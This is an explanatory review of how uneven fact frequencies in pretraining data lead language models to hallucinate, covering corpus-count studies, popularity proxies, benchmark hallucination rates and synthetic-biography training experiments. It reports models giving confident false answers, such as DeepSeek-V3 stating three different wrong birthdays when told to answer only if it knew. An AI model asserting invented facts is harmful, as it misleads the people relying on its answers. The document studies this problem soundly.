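# How uneven fact frequencies in pretraining data produce factual hallucinations in language models

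## How facts are spread through training text, and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, using probabilities learned from a very large body of training text. When asked for facts, it sometimes produces a hallucination, which is a plausible but false statement presented as fact. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, but they often get a little-known person's birthday or dissertation title wrong. The training text mentions the capitals many times and the dissertations hardly at all. Researchers have tried to work out how much of the difference in errors comes from this difference in frequency.

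Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example of hallucination in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

### Pretraining as next-token prediction

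A model picks up most of its factual knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of its training. The developers take a corpus (a collection of documents that can run to trillions of words), cut it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the tokens that actually came next become a little more probable. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, write the quantity that this process makes small, the loss, as

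$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}} \sum_{i=1}^{|x|} \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i};\theta)$$

Here x is a sequence of tokens from the corpus D, x_i is its i-th token, x_{<i} denotes the tokens before x_i, θ denotes the parameters, and E is the average over the corpus. The right token adds about 0.69 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if the model gives it a probability of one in a hundred. The formula has no term for truth or importance, so a sentence that occurs 10,000 times in the corpus has 10,000 times the weight of one that occurs once.

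Researchers usually break a fact into a subject, a relation and an object. In "Paris is the capital of France", these are Paris, "capital of" and France. To predict the last word well, the model has to give the object a high probability given the subject and the relation, so it learns the fact as a by-product of learning the wording. This scheme is a simplification, because relations in ordinary prose can be more complicated. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) draws its facts from Wikipedia prose, and so treats a fact as a proposition about two entities, such as people, places, works or dates.

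The loss also shapes how confident a model is. If a phrase occurs many times in the corpus, followed by one word 70% of the time and by another 30% of the time, the loss is lowest when the model gives the two words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Over a whole corpus, this pushes models toward calibration, which means that the probabilities they assign to outcomes match how often those outcomes occur. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compare this to weather forecasting in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of such days. A model with no information about someone's birthday can still be well calibrated if it gives every day of the year the same probability. But if it has to complete a sentence stating the birthday, the date it produces will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

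Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred responses. Post-training can worsen a model's calibration. In OpenAI data that Kalai and colleagues reprint in their 2025 paper, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Post-training can also teach a model to abstain from answering, for instance by saying "I don't know". Much of the evidence on rare facts comes from closed-book questions, which are factual questions that the model must answer without search or supplied documents, because search results would make it hard to tell what the model's parameters contain.

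### Zipf's law and the long tail

Zipf's law is the empirical observation that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank among the most common words in a language. The second most common word occurs about half as often as the first, and the third about a third as often. Mentions of entities follow a similar pattern.

If a corpus mentions one million entities with frequencies exactly proportional to 1/rank, the total number of mentions is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/1,000,000, or about 14.39. The first 1,000 terms add up to about 7.49, so the top 0.1% of entities receive about 52% of all mentions. The last 500,000 terms add up to only 0.69, so the bottom half receives about 5%. If the corpus contains a billion mentions, the top entity gets about 70 million, the thousandth about 70,000 and the last about 70.

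Counts from real text have the same general shape. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts country names in the training text of OLMo-2, a family of models whose training data is public. China occurs 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million times, and even Luxembourg is much more common than most named entities. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that 99.7% of Wikipedia entities fall outside the most heavily linked group. *KALA* (2022) gives counts for NewsQA, a question-answering dataset built from CNN articles. Of its roughly 60,000 entities, more than 20,000 occur exactly once, while CNN itself occurs about 20,000 times. NewsQA is tiny compared with a pretraining corpus, so its exact share of names that occur once does not apply to pretraining data.

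These are all counts of names, not of stated facts. An exposure to a fact is one occasion in training when the model processes a statement of that fact, and most mentions of an entity state some other fact about it or none. If each of the 70 mentions of the last entity in the example states one of twenty facts, with frequencies again proportional to 1/rank, the most common fact gets about 19 exposures and the rarest about one.

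Facts are also harder to count than names. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) approximates this by counting a fact whenever its subject and object occur in the same sentence, so a sentence that names both the Boeing 747 and Boeing counts as a statement of who makes the plane. This method misses facts stated across two sentences and wrongly counts sentences that mention both names for some other reason.

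A head fact appears very often in the training text, and a tail fact appears rarely. No agreed number separates them. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, surveyed the field and found no single accepted definition of long-tail knowledge. Some studies use Wikipedia page views instead of counts. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, compared page views for 2,000 entities with counts from a fully indexed corpus of 7.4 trillion tokens. The average rank correlation was about 0.76 over all the entities, but only 0.10 within the rarest 200 of each type. Part of the drop comes from the narrower range, since the correlation also falls, to 0.41, within the 200 most common. Still, page views are a poor guide to differences within the tail.

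### How rarity can lead to errors

A fact may appear too few times in training for a model to store it. Each exposure moves the parameters a little toward the right answer, but training on everything else moves them too. Badhe and colleagues describe the training signal for a rare fact as sparse, noisy and liable to disappear under later updates. On this account, storage depends on the number of exposures, and a fact with enough of them would be stored however common its neighbours were.

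How strongly a more common fact competes with a rarer one depends instead on the ratio of their frequencies. Liu and colleagues imagine a corpus that describes Brand A's shoes as red 1,000 times for each time it describes Brand B's shoes as blue. A model that ignores the brand and always gives "red" a probability of 1,000/1,001 has a total loss of about 7.9 on the colour words in those 1,001 sentences. Learning to use the brand can reduce the loss by no more than that. If the two colours were equally common, the loss from ignoring the brand would be about 694. The pressure to tell the brands apart is thus almost ninety times weaker in the lopsided corpus. As a result, the model may well answer "red" to a question about Brand B, an effect known as overshadowing.

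When a corpus states a fact once or never, hallucinations about it stem more from the text than from how the model learns. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) uses Kalai and Vempala's distinction between systematic facts, which follow from rules, and arbitrary facts, which do not. A model can work out that 2.345754 is less than 8.754 without having seen the comparison, but it cannot work out the year the novel *The Shining* was published. If a corpus contains many arbitrary facts exactly once, it probably omits many others like them. This idea underlies a theorem that links a calibrated base model's hallucination rate to the share of these one-off facts. Models also seem to handle nonexistent concepts much like very rare ones. On *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on invented concepts, models behaved much as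 they did on rare real ones.

A real tail fact tends to have several of these problems at once, so a correlation between frequency and accuracy cannot separate them on its own. If a new corpus had ten times as many statements of every fact, in the same proportions, the shortage of exposures should ease. The 1,000-to-1 ratio of red to blue shoes would remain, along with any harm it causes. Facts that the old corpus never stated would still be missing.

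### Storing a fact, recalling it, and choosing to answer

When a model gives a wrong answer about a rare fact, it may never have encoded the fact (stored it in its parameters), or it may have encoded the fact but failed to recall it when asked. The wrong answer alone does not show which happened. Calderon and colleagues illustrate this with the band Oasis, which played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may name the club when asked about Oasis but fail to name Oasis when asked about the club.

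They measured the distinction without looking inside the model. A model counts as having encoded a fact if, when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to the fact, it correctly completes the passage or answers a question about the fact in more than half of its gradable attempts. It counts as knowing the fact only if it meets the same threshold without the passage on each of four questions, two in each direction. Because encoding requires passing only one test and knowing requires passing all four, the definitions themselves produce some of the gap between the two. The gap was still large, with frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoding 95–98% of the 2,150 facts but failing to recall between a quarter and a third of them directly.

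Neither failure forces a model to give a false answer, because it can still abstain. Why it answers anyway is a separate question, with its own evidence and remedies. DeepSeek-V3 may or may not have had Kalai's birthday stored in its parameters, but it gave a date three times even though the prompt allowed it to give none.

### What a "hallucination rate" measures

Published hallucination rates often cannot be compared because they use different denominators. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on 6,000 difficult closed-book questions. It defines the hallucination rate as the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, which includes partly correct answers and abstentions. OpenAI's GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. It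 therefore answered about 49% of all the questions incorrectly, not 81%, because the rate applies only to the 61% it did not get right.

*KGHaluBench* (2026) divides hallucinated responses by all responses except abstentions, and adds a second rate based on incorrect facts within the responses. In their 2026 experiments, Kalai and colleagues divide by all questions. The choice of measure can change which model looks better, as it does when GPT-5 is compared with Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model. Haiku answered 16% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 26% by Jackson and colleagues' measure.

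| Incorrect answers as a share of | GPT-5 (high) | Claude 4.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 49% | 22% |
| questions not answered correctly | 81% | 26% |
| answers that were either fully correct or incorrect | 56% | 58% |

GPT-5 is three times as prone to hallucination as Haiku by the measure in the middle row. The two are about level by the measure in the bottom row, because Haiku gave far fewer false answers but also far fewer true ones.

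Newer models do much better. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' October 2026 revision, dropped questions that had become too easy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on it, at 68%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. That rate again covers only the questions Argon did not get right, and on nearly all of those it abstained or gave a partly correct answer.

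### Falsehoods copied from the training text

Some false statements that language models produce come directly from the corpus. Large collections of web text contain misconceptions, conspiracy theories and plain mistakes, and base models reproduce them. Unlike errors about rare facts, these errors become more likely with more exposures, because the training loss does not depend on whether a statement is true. Post-training reduces some of them. Kalai and colleagues distinguish these errors from the ones their 2025 theory covers. The theory assumes that the training text contains no false statements, and it still predicts that base models will hallucinate. Cleaning up the corpus would therefore not solve the problem of rare facts.

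Errors that contradict the prompt are another category. For example, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably more because of how models split words into tokens than because of how often any fact occurs.

A researcher has to search the training corpus to tell a copied falsehood from an invented one, and the developers of most commercial models do not publish their corpora. Asking the same question several times gives weaker evidence. A copied error should tend to come out the same way each time, whereas DeepSeek-V3 gave three different answers when asked for the same birthday. Repeating the question does not help when the model gives a common fact in place of a rare one, because that error can be just as consistent as a copied one.

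## Studies that count facts in training corpora

Some developers publish the text they trained their models on, so researchers can count how often it mentions a fact and check whether the model gets the fact right. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues did this on a large scale in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). They could not read hundreds of gigabytes of text to see what each document states, so they counted the documents that mention both the entity in a question and the entity in its answer. For the question of which city Dante was born in, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

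### Counting documents that mention both entities

The method starts with entity linking, where a program finds the names in a text and matches each one to an entry in a database, so that "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as one person. Kandpal and colleagues ran a linker called DBpedia Spotlight over 2.1 terabytes of text from five corpora, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. Two of the corpora, the Pile and the English part of ROOTS, are training data for families of open models.

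They then linked the entities in two question sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For each question, they took the most common entity among the accepted answers and paired it with the question entity that appears with it in the most documents. The number of documents that mention both is the question's relevant document count. They dropped questions with a count of zero, because a zero probably meant a linking error. Their curves therefore have no point for facts that never appear in the corpus.

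Finally, they tested the models closed-book on the questions, using GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 20 billion parameters, trained on the Pile, and BLOOM models with 560 million to 176 billion, trained on ROOTS. Each prompt began with four sample questions and answers, and a reply counted as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted answer. They grouped the questions into bins by number of documents (1–10, 10–100 and so on) and averaged the accuracy in each bin.

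On TriviaQA, the accuracy of the largest BLOOM model rose from 25% on questions with about 10 relevant documents to over 55% on questions with about 10,000, or roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was more than four times as accurate as the smallest. Accuracy followed similar curves for the GPT-Neo models and on Natural Questions.

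Accuracy also correlates with how often the question's entity appears in the corpus, and with how often the answer's entity does. But these correlations disappeared among questions whose two entities appear together in fewer than five documents. A model seems to need text that connects the two entities, and having one famous entity does not help much.

These results show how accurate the models were but not how often they hallucinated, because Kandpal and colleagues did not count abstentions separately from false answers. Most of the errors were presumably false statements, since the sample questions all had answers.

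### Removing the documents and training again

To test whether questions about rare facts are harder for some reason unrelated to the corpus, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of web text. They binned TriviaQA questions by number of relevant documents, picked 100 from each bin, deleted every document that counted as relevant to any of them, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models differed little on questions that had few, because the first model also got most of those wrong.

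Both models answered the same questions, so question difficulty cannot explain the drop. The deleted documents clearly mattered, but it is less clear that they mattered because they stated the facts. The deletion removed about 30% of C4, far more text than is needed to state a few hundred trivia facts, so most of those documents must have mentioned the two entities for other reasons. The second model was therefore also trained on much less general information about the same people and places, and it trained for 30% fewer steps.

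The experiment also removed every occurrence of each fact, so it cannot show how much accuracy improves between 10 and 100 exposures. It is least informative about rare facts, because the first model's accuracy on them was already low.

### How large a model would the tail need?

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to do well on rare facts. They took the Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents and plotted BLOOM's accuracy against the logarithm of its size. The points fell almost exactly on a straight line. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match human annotators or a strong system built for the task. They give a smaller figure, 10^15, in their introduction. The largest BLOOM model they tested was about 300 times the size of the smallest, and the estimate of 10^18 is more than five million times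 larger still.

Larger corpora would probably not eliminate errors on rare facts. If accuracy rises by ten points for every tenfold increase in relevant documents, five times as much text adds only about seven points. Training on different text would not help much, because the same facts tend to be rare in every corpus studied. When TriviaQA questions were ranked by how many relevant documents each corpus contained, the correlations between corpora ranged from 0.87 to 0.97.

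Later models have done much better on rare facts with far fewer than 10^18 parameters. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models on long-tail facts for which the sources give more than one account. Open-weight models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave all the documented accounts for about 5% of the facts on average. The best open-weight model with more than a trillion (10^12) parameters did so for 52%. This test used different questions from the 2022 estimate, and nobody can redo the original plot for commercial models whose training text is secret. Still, the estimate was based on the assumption that only size would change, and developers have since changed training data and methods as well.

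Frequency still matters in newer models. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references and found that accuracy rose with the amount of published work on the topic. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted entities by how many statements a database holds about them. GPT-5.4 produced 24% of the expected facts about the least documented entities and 39% about the best documented ones. The share of its statements that were correct hardly changed (76% and 79%), so it mostly produced fewer statements about obscure entities rather than filling the gap with false ones. Llama 4 Scout, a weaker model, produced between 6% and 8% of the expected facts at every level of documentation.

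### Popularity as a substitute for counting

Linking entities across a whole corpus takes a lot of computation, and it is impossible when the corpus is private. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) replaced corpus counts with the monthly Wikipedia page views of a question's subject. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, by sampling facts from the public database Wikidata. The questions cover 16 relations, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. All questions about a relation use the same wording, so those about famous and obscure subjects differ only in the subject's name.

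Of the ten models tested, the best GPT-3 model answered 35% of the questions correctly and the largest GPT-Neo model 25%. In almost every relation, accuracy rose with the subject's page views. The correlation was about 0.4 for the best GPT-3 model and 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo model. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, the GPT-Neo models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and GPT-3 scored 19%. Larger models did better mainly on subjects with more than 10,000 page views a month.

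Even these low scores probably overstate what the models knew about the tail, because some relations are easy to guess. A person's name often suggests a nationality, and a model that answers "red" to every question about colour will sometimes be right. On questions about countries, accuracy was high and had no clear link to popularity.

Mallen and colleagues concluded that larger models are barely better at recalling rare facts, while Kandpal and colleagues found a steady gain with size. These results differ less than they seem to, because a gain that needs 10^18 parameters to reach human accuracy would look almost flat over the range of model sizes tested on PopQA. Both groups found that retrieval helped most on rare facts.

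Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Head-to-Tail*, counted false answers separately from abstentions, which the other two studies did not. They wrote 18,171 questions from databases of films, books, academic work and general knowledge, and told the models to reply "unsure" if they were not confident. They ranked the entities by popularity, using views or votes where available and otherwise the number of recorded facts or works. They then split the ranking, from most to least popular, into a head, torso and tail that each had a third of the total popularity. In the film database, the head contains 767 titles and the tail 7.5 million, or 99.9% of all titles.

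The first two columns of figures below are theirs, and the other two follow from them. "Wrong" includes partly wrong answers.

| Model and group | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, head | 40% | 23% | 36% | 37% |
| GPT-4, torso | 33% | 20% | 47% | 37% |
| GPT-4, tail | 19% | 16% | 65% | 46% |
| Llama 2 70B, head | 16% | 30% | 54% | 65% |
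| Llama 2 70B, torso | 13% | 33% | 54% | 71% |
| Llama 2 70B, tail | 6% | 39% | 55% | 86% |

Both models were less accurate on questions about the tail, but GPT-4 gave fewer false answers there than it did about the head, because it declined nearly two-thirds of the tail questions. When it did answer, its answers about the tail were still the least reliable. Llama 2 declined about as often in every group, so most of its lost accuracy turned into false answers. Whether rarity produces more hallucinations therefore depends on how reliably the model abstains when it would otherwise answer wrongly.

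### Newer counts on open corpora

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, tested 24 models on 12,671 facts and tried to improve on the raw document count. The problem they saw is that a common name occurs in many contexts, which makes any one association with it less distinctive. Their measure compares P(s,o), the share of documents that mention both the subject s and the object o, with the share to expect if the two names occurred independently:

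$$I(s,o) = P(s,o)\,\log_2 \frac{P(s,o)}{P(s)\,P(o)}$$

Suppose two companies have their headquarters in the same city. The corpus has a billion documents, of which a million mention the city, and each company shares 10,000 documents with it. The first company's name occurs in 20,000 documents, so by chance it would share about 20 with the city. The actual count is 500 times that, which gives a score of about 9, the base-2 logarithm of 500. The second company's name is also an ordinary word and occurs in 5 million documents, so by chance it would share 5,000 with the city. The actual count is only twice that, which gives a score of 1. The first company therefore scores about nine times as high, even though the raw counts are equal.

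After taking a further logarithm and rescaling, Jiang and colleagues grouped facts with similar scores and compared the scores with each group's accuracy. For Pythia-12B, another open model trained on the Pile, the raw count explained 60% of the variation between groups, and the new measure explained 85%. They conclude that models retain distinctive associations more easily. A simpler possible explanation is that the new measure discounts documents where two common names appear together by chance, and so comes closer to the true number of exposures. Neither measure predicts single facts well. The typical error for one fact was about 30 percentage points with the raw count and about 27 with the new measure.

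The largest model in each of four families was only 53–63% accurate even on the highest-scoring facts. Jiang and colleagues see this as evidence of a limit on what pretraining can retain. Some of the shortfall may come from the test, which asked base models to complete sentences. One birthplace template was "[S]'s life began in", which a model could just as naturally complete with a year.

Frequency also predicts accuracy while a model is still learning. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) examined OLMo, a fully open model, at six points in its training. The chance of correct recall rose with the logarithm of a fact's frequency, both across languages and within English.

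*LMEnt* uses a smaller corpus but labels it much more carefully. It marks the entities in 3.6 billion tokens of Wikipedia, including mentions such as "the team" and "their", and trains models of up to a billion parameters on that text. The models' accuracy on PopQA was 66% for questions whose subject and answer often occur together, but 7.4% overall. OLMo-2-1B, which had about a thousand times as much training text, reached 74% and 13.9%, so models of this size still missed most of the rarer facts even with far more data.

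### When the order of the question matters

*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) tested relations that hold both ways, such as being siblings, and found that a model often does better in one direction than the other. OLMo2-13B agreed that the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but not that Raul Maradona has a sibling named Diego Maradona. Document counts alone can't explain this difference, because the number of documents that mention both men is the same whichever of them the question starts from.

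One study measured how often entities occur in Dolma, an 11-terabyte open corpus, by searching for every English name of each entity and adding up the matches. About two-thirds of the entities occurred fewer than 1,000 times, and only about 5% occurred more than 100,000 times. For pairs in which one entity occurred more than 100,000 times and the other occurred fewer, the study asked OLMo2-32B yes-or-no questions with the two entities in both orders. The table shows how often the model correctly answered yes.

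| Occurrences of the rarer person | Spouse, famous person first | Spouse, rarer person first | Sibling, famous person first | Sibling, rarer person first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1,000 | 71% | 45% | 79% | 68% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 77% | 59% | 84% | 80% |
| 10,000–100,000 | 75% | 66% | 84% | 84% |

When both people were famous, the order of the names made no significant difference. It made almost no difference for the rarest pairs of neighbouring places, where the model recognised only about 15% of the facts in either order. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B also recognised more facts when the famous name came first.

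He and colleagues suspect that sentences tend to begin with the better-known entity. A model that learns to predict text from left to right would then get more practice at predicting the obscure name from the famous one. They did not count how often each order occurs in the corpus, so this remains a guess. They also asked only about true facts, so the result could also arise because the model says yes more readily when a question opens with a familiar name. They counted names in Dolma, but OLMo-2's main pretraining corpus is a different mix, OLMo-mix-1124.

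If the effect is real, a single number for each fact is not enough, because a model can access a fact when asked about it in one direction but not in the other. Calderon and colleagues, who tested recall instead of recognition, likewise found more failures on long-tail facts and on reversed questions.

### How the counts go wrong

The number of documents that mention two entities can differ greatly from the number that state the fact connecting them. Suppose the botanist Ilse Marrow was born in the town of Harrowmere and later ran its botanical garden. A linker finds 200 documents that mention both her and the town, but 170 of them are about the garden and don't mention her birth, so only 30 state the fact. The linker misses another 20 that state it, 12 because they use her maiden name and 8 because they say she was "born in the town" without naming it. The training data therefore contains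 50 documents that state the fact, not 200. Now suppose a composer and his birthplace also appear together in 200 documents, all of them short biographies that say he was born there. Both facts are plotted at the same frequency, although four times as many documents state the second.

The 170 documents about the garden could also help the model guess Marrow's birthplace. If it has learned to associate her with Harrowmere, it may name the town without having learned where she was born.

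Kandpal and colleagues checked their counts by reading one counted document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained some relevant information, and the remaining 40% were irrelevant. The check did not measure how many relevant documents the linker missed.

String matching can also miscount mentions of an entity. "Buffalo" may mean the city or its football team, the Buffalo Bills, and an article about the team may call it only "the Bills" for several paragraphs. *LMEnt* compared searching by name with searching by its entity labels. The share of retrieved passages that mentioned the right entity fell as low as 27% with name searches but stayed above 97% with the labels.

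Searches for exact sentences, by contrast, undercount. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out that they miss a copy if it has a different quotation mark or line break, so the count is a minimum. An offline search index can also return nothing, which looks the same as a true zero. The public index for OLMo-2 leaves out the text from the last stage of pretraining.

The same entity can have different names in questions as well as in the corpus. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked about the same facts using different names for the same entity. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but gave that of Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms, as actor. In a trial on PopQA questions, changing the name turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, in 24% of cases. Aliases and abbreviations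 did more harm than changes of spelling, which did little.

They also counted how often each entity appears in the corpus, both under all its names combined and under each name separately. For questions that used an entity's standard name, the combined count predicted accuracy better than the count for that name alone, so mentions under one name seem to help with questions that use another. The correlations between these counts and accuracy were weak, though, at most 0.2 with the other count held fixed. They also had to drop about 86% of their test items because the linker never found the entity or the name in the corpus. The dropped items must have included many of the rarest cases.

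Page views avoid these problems but introduce others. Mozafari and colleagues found almost no agreement between page views and corpus counts among the rarest entities. Page views also measure interest in a subject rather than how often a particular fact about it is stated. Some facts about famous people are obscure, which may be one reason GPT-4 answered only 46% of the questions about the most popular tenth of the head in Sun and colleagues' test.

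Rare facts may also be harder to recall for reasons other than how often they appear in training data. Kandpal and colleagues tested how well people answered the same Natural Questions items with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant pretraining documents, so those questions are not badly worded or unusually confusing. But this test doesn't rule out difficulties that arise only when answering from memory. For example, an obscure entity may share its name with a famous one, which could cause errors in recall but wouldn't mislead a person reading the right page. When asked who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996, GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, whose novel of that title is much better known, instead of Stuart Woods.

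### Reciting a text and knowing a fact

Many studies of memorisation measure whether a model can repeat its training text word for word. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) distinguishes this from recalling facts. Frequency can affect the two differently, so results about one may not apply to the other.

In *Beyond Frequency*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave Pythia models the first 32 tokens of about 10,000 passages from the Pile and compared the 32 tokens the models generated next with the original. They scored each passage by the share of adjacent token pairs in the original that the model reproduced, and called it memorised if the score was above one half. Pythia-12B's average score on memorised passages rose only from 0.95 to 0.99 as the number of repetitions increased from 0 to 60. Its average on the other passages stayed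 level at first and then fell from 0.18 to zero.

This result does not show that repetition matters little, because Zhang and colleagues sorted the passages by score before comparing their scores. If repetition raises a passage's score from 0.4 to 0.9, the passage moves from one group to the other, and neither group's average shows the full gain. They also counted repeated text rather than repeated facts, and a fact can occur in a thousand differently worded sentences, none of which the model could recite.

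In a further test, 30 of the 32 opening tokens were replaced with random ones. The scores of memorised passages fell by 0.6, because the model had lost the cue it needed to continue the text. Someone who knows a fact can state it even when the question is worded differently from the source. A model might complete a sentence from Ilse Marrow's obituary when given its opening, but be unable to say where she was born.

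## Training experiments on how many exposures a fact needs

Counts from real corpora don't show clearly how many exposures a fact needs, because they only approximate exposures and models can guess some answers. Several research groups have avoided both problems by inventing facts and adding them to the training text. They then know how often the model sees each fact, and the model cannot have learned it anywhere else.

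### Invented biographies

Many of these experiments use a set of artificial biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) introduced in *Physics of Language Models*. Their program gives each of 100,000 imaginary people a unique name and picks a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random. A sixth attribute, the city where the person works, depends on the employer's headquarters. The program then writes one sentence for each attribute, using one of about 50 templates. In one biography, Anya Briar Forger was born on 2 October 1996, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta. Each biography counts as one exposure to each fact in it.

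Because the program picks the attributes independently, neither Forger's name nor her university helps predict her employer. A model that names employers correctly more often than chance must have stored those facts. The work city, however, can be deduced from the employer, and a model that always answers "New York" is right 13.7% of the time. When Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) adapted the biographies for *How do language models learn facts?*, they picked the work city at random too, so that no attribute followed from another.

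### The same fact in different words

Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model with 124 million parameters on one biography per person, showing it each biography 540 times. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on questions and answers about half of the people and asked it about the other half. The model could continue the biographies almost perfectly, but it answered only 9.7% of the new questions correctly. When each person had five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order, it answered 96.6% correctly.

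In the first version, the sentences always came in the same order, with the employer near the end. The model could therefore predict the employer from the preceding sentences without linking it to the person's name. To test this, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read the employer from the model's internal activity at several points in a biography. With one biography per person, the classifiers were right only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer. With five varied biographies per person, they were right nearly 100% of the time, even before the text had mentioned any attribute.

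More repetition did not solve the problem, as a model with 682 million parameters also failed after 1,350 passes over the single biographies. The number of exposures therefore does not fully predict how well a model can learn a fact. In a real corpus, frequent facts probably also appear in more wordings, so their advantage in corpus studies may come partly from this variety.

Varied wording is not always necessary. When the pretraining text also included questions and answers about half of the people, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography.

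Text about other people can also help a model recall facts about someone it has rarely seen. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each to the training data, left the original people with one each, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the training text contained nothing new about them. The model seems to have learned from the celebrity biographies to attach attributes to names, and then done so for everyone. General text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect, so the common facts apparently need to resemble the rare ones in form. This is the opposite of overshadowing, where a common fact makes a similar rare one harder to recall.

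### How much a model can store

A model might also fail to learn a fact because it has run out of room. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much models can store, in bits. An attribute with n equally likely values takes log₂ n bits, so one major out of 100 takes about 6.6. A model that has narrowed the choice to two equally likely majors has stored 5.6 of those bits. Multiplying the number of options for a person's pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer gives the total for one person, leaving out the name:

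$$\log_2(2 \times 67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263) \approx 47.6 \text{ bits}$$

Researchers trained models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters on facts about up to 20 million invented people. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored at most about 2 bits of information per parameter, whatever their depth or width. After 100 exposures, the maximum was about 1 bit. A model with 100 million parameters could store the facts about roughly 4.2 million people at 1,000 exposures and 2.1 million at 100, not counting the bits needed for their names.

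These limits apply to a model with more facts to learn than it can hold. When the facts needed at most 1.8 bits per parameter, models learned nearly all of them within 1,000 exposures. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the content of English Wikipedia and all English textbooks. If much larger models can also store 2 bits per parameter, they should have room for many tail facts, and would more likely miss them because of too few exposures than because of too little capacity.

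That estimate comes from training text that contains only useful facts. When seven-eighths of the tokens were junk, the model's capacity for useful facts at 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20. Even at 1,000 exposures with junk, capacity was 1.3 times lower than at 100 exposures without it. Putting a special token at the start of every useful passage reduced the drop from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, so much of the problem seems to be that the model cannot distinguish useful text from junk.

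Model design also matters more for rarer facts. Llama and Mistral models use gated MLP layers, which reduced capacity by a factor of about 1.3 at 100 exposures but made almost no difference at 1,000. *Physics of Language Models* (2025), a later part of the series, still uses the 100-exposure test to compare model designs.

### Rare facts within ordinary web text

In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) mixed biographies of 20,000 invented people into ordinary web text. They divided the people into nine equal groups. Each person in the first group appeared once in a billion tokens of text, each person in the second appeared twice, and the number kept doubling to 256 in the ninth. Their model, which had about 42 million parameters, rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% to 80% between about 10 and 100 exposures.

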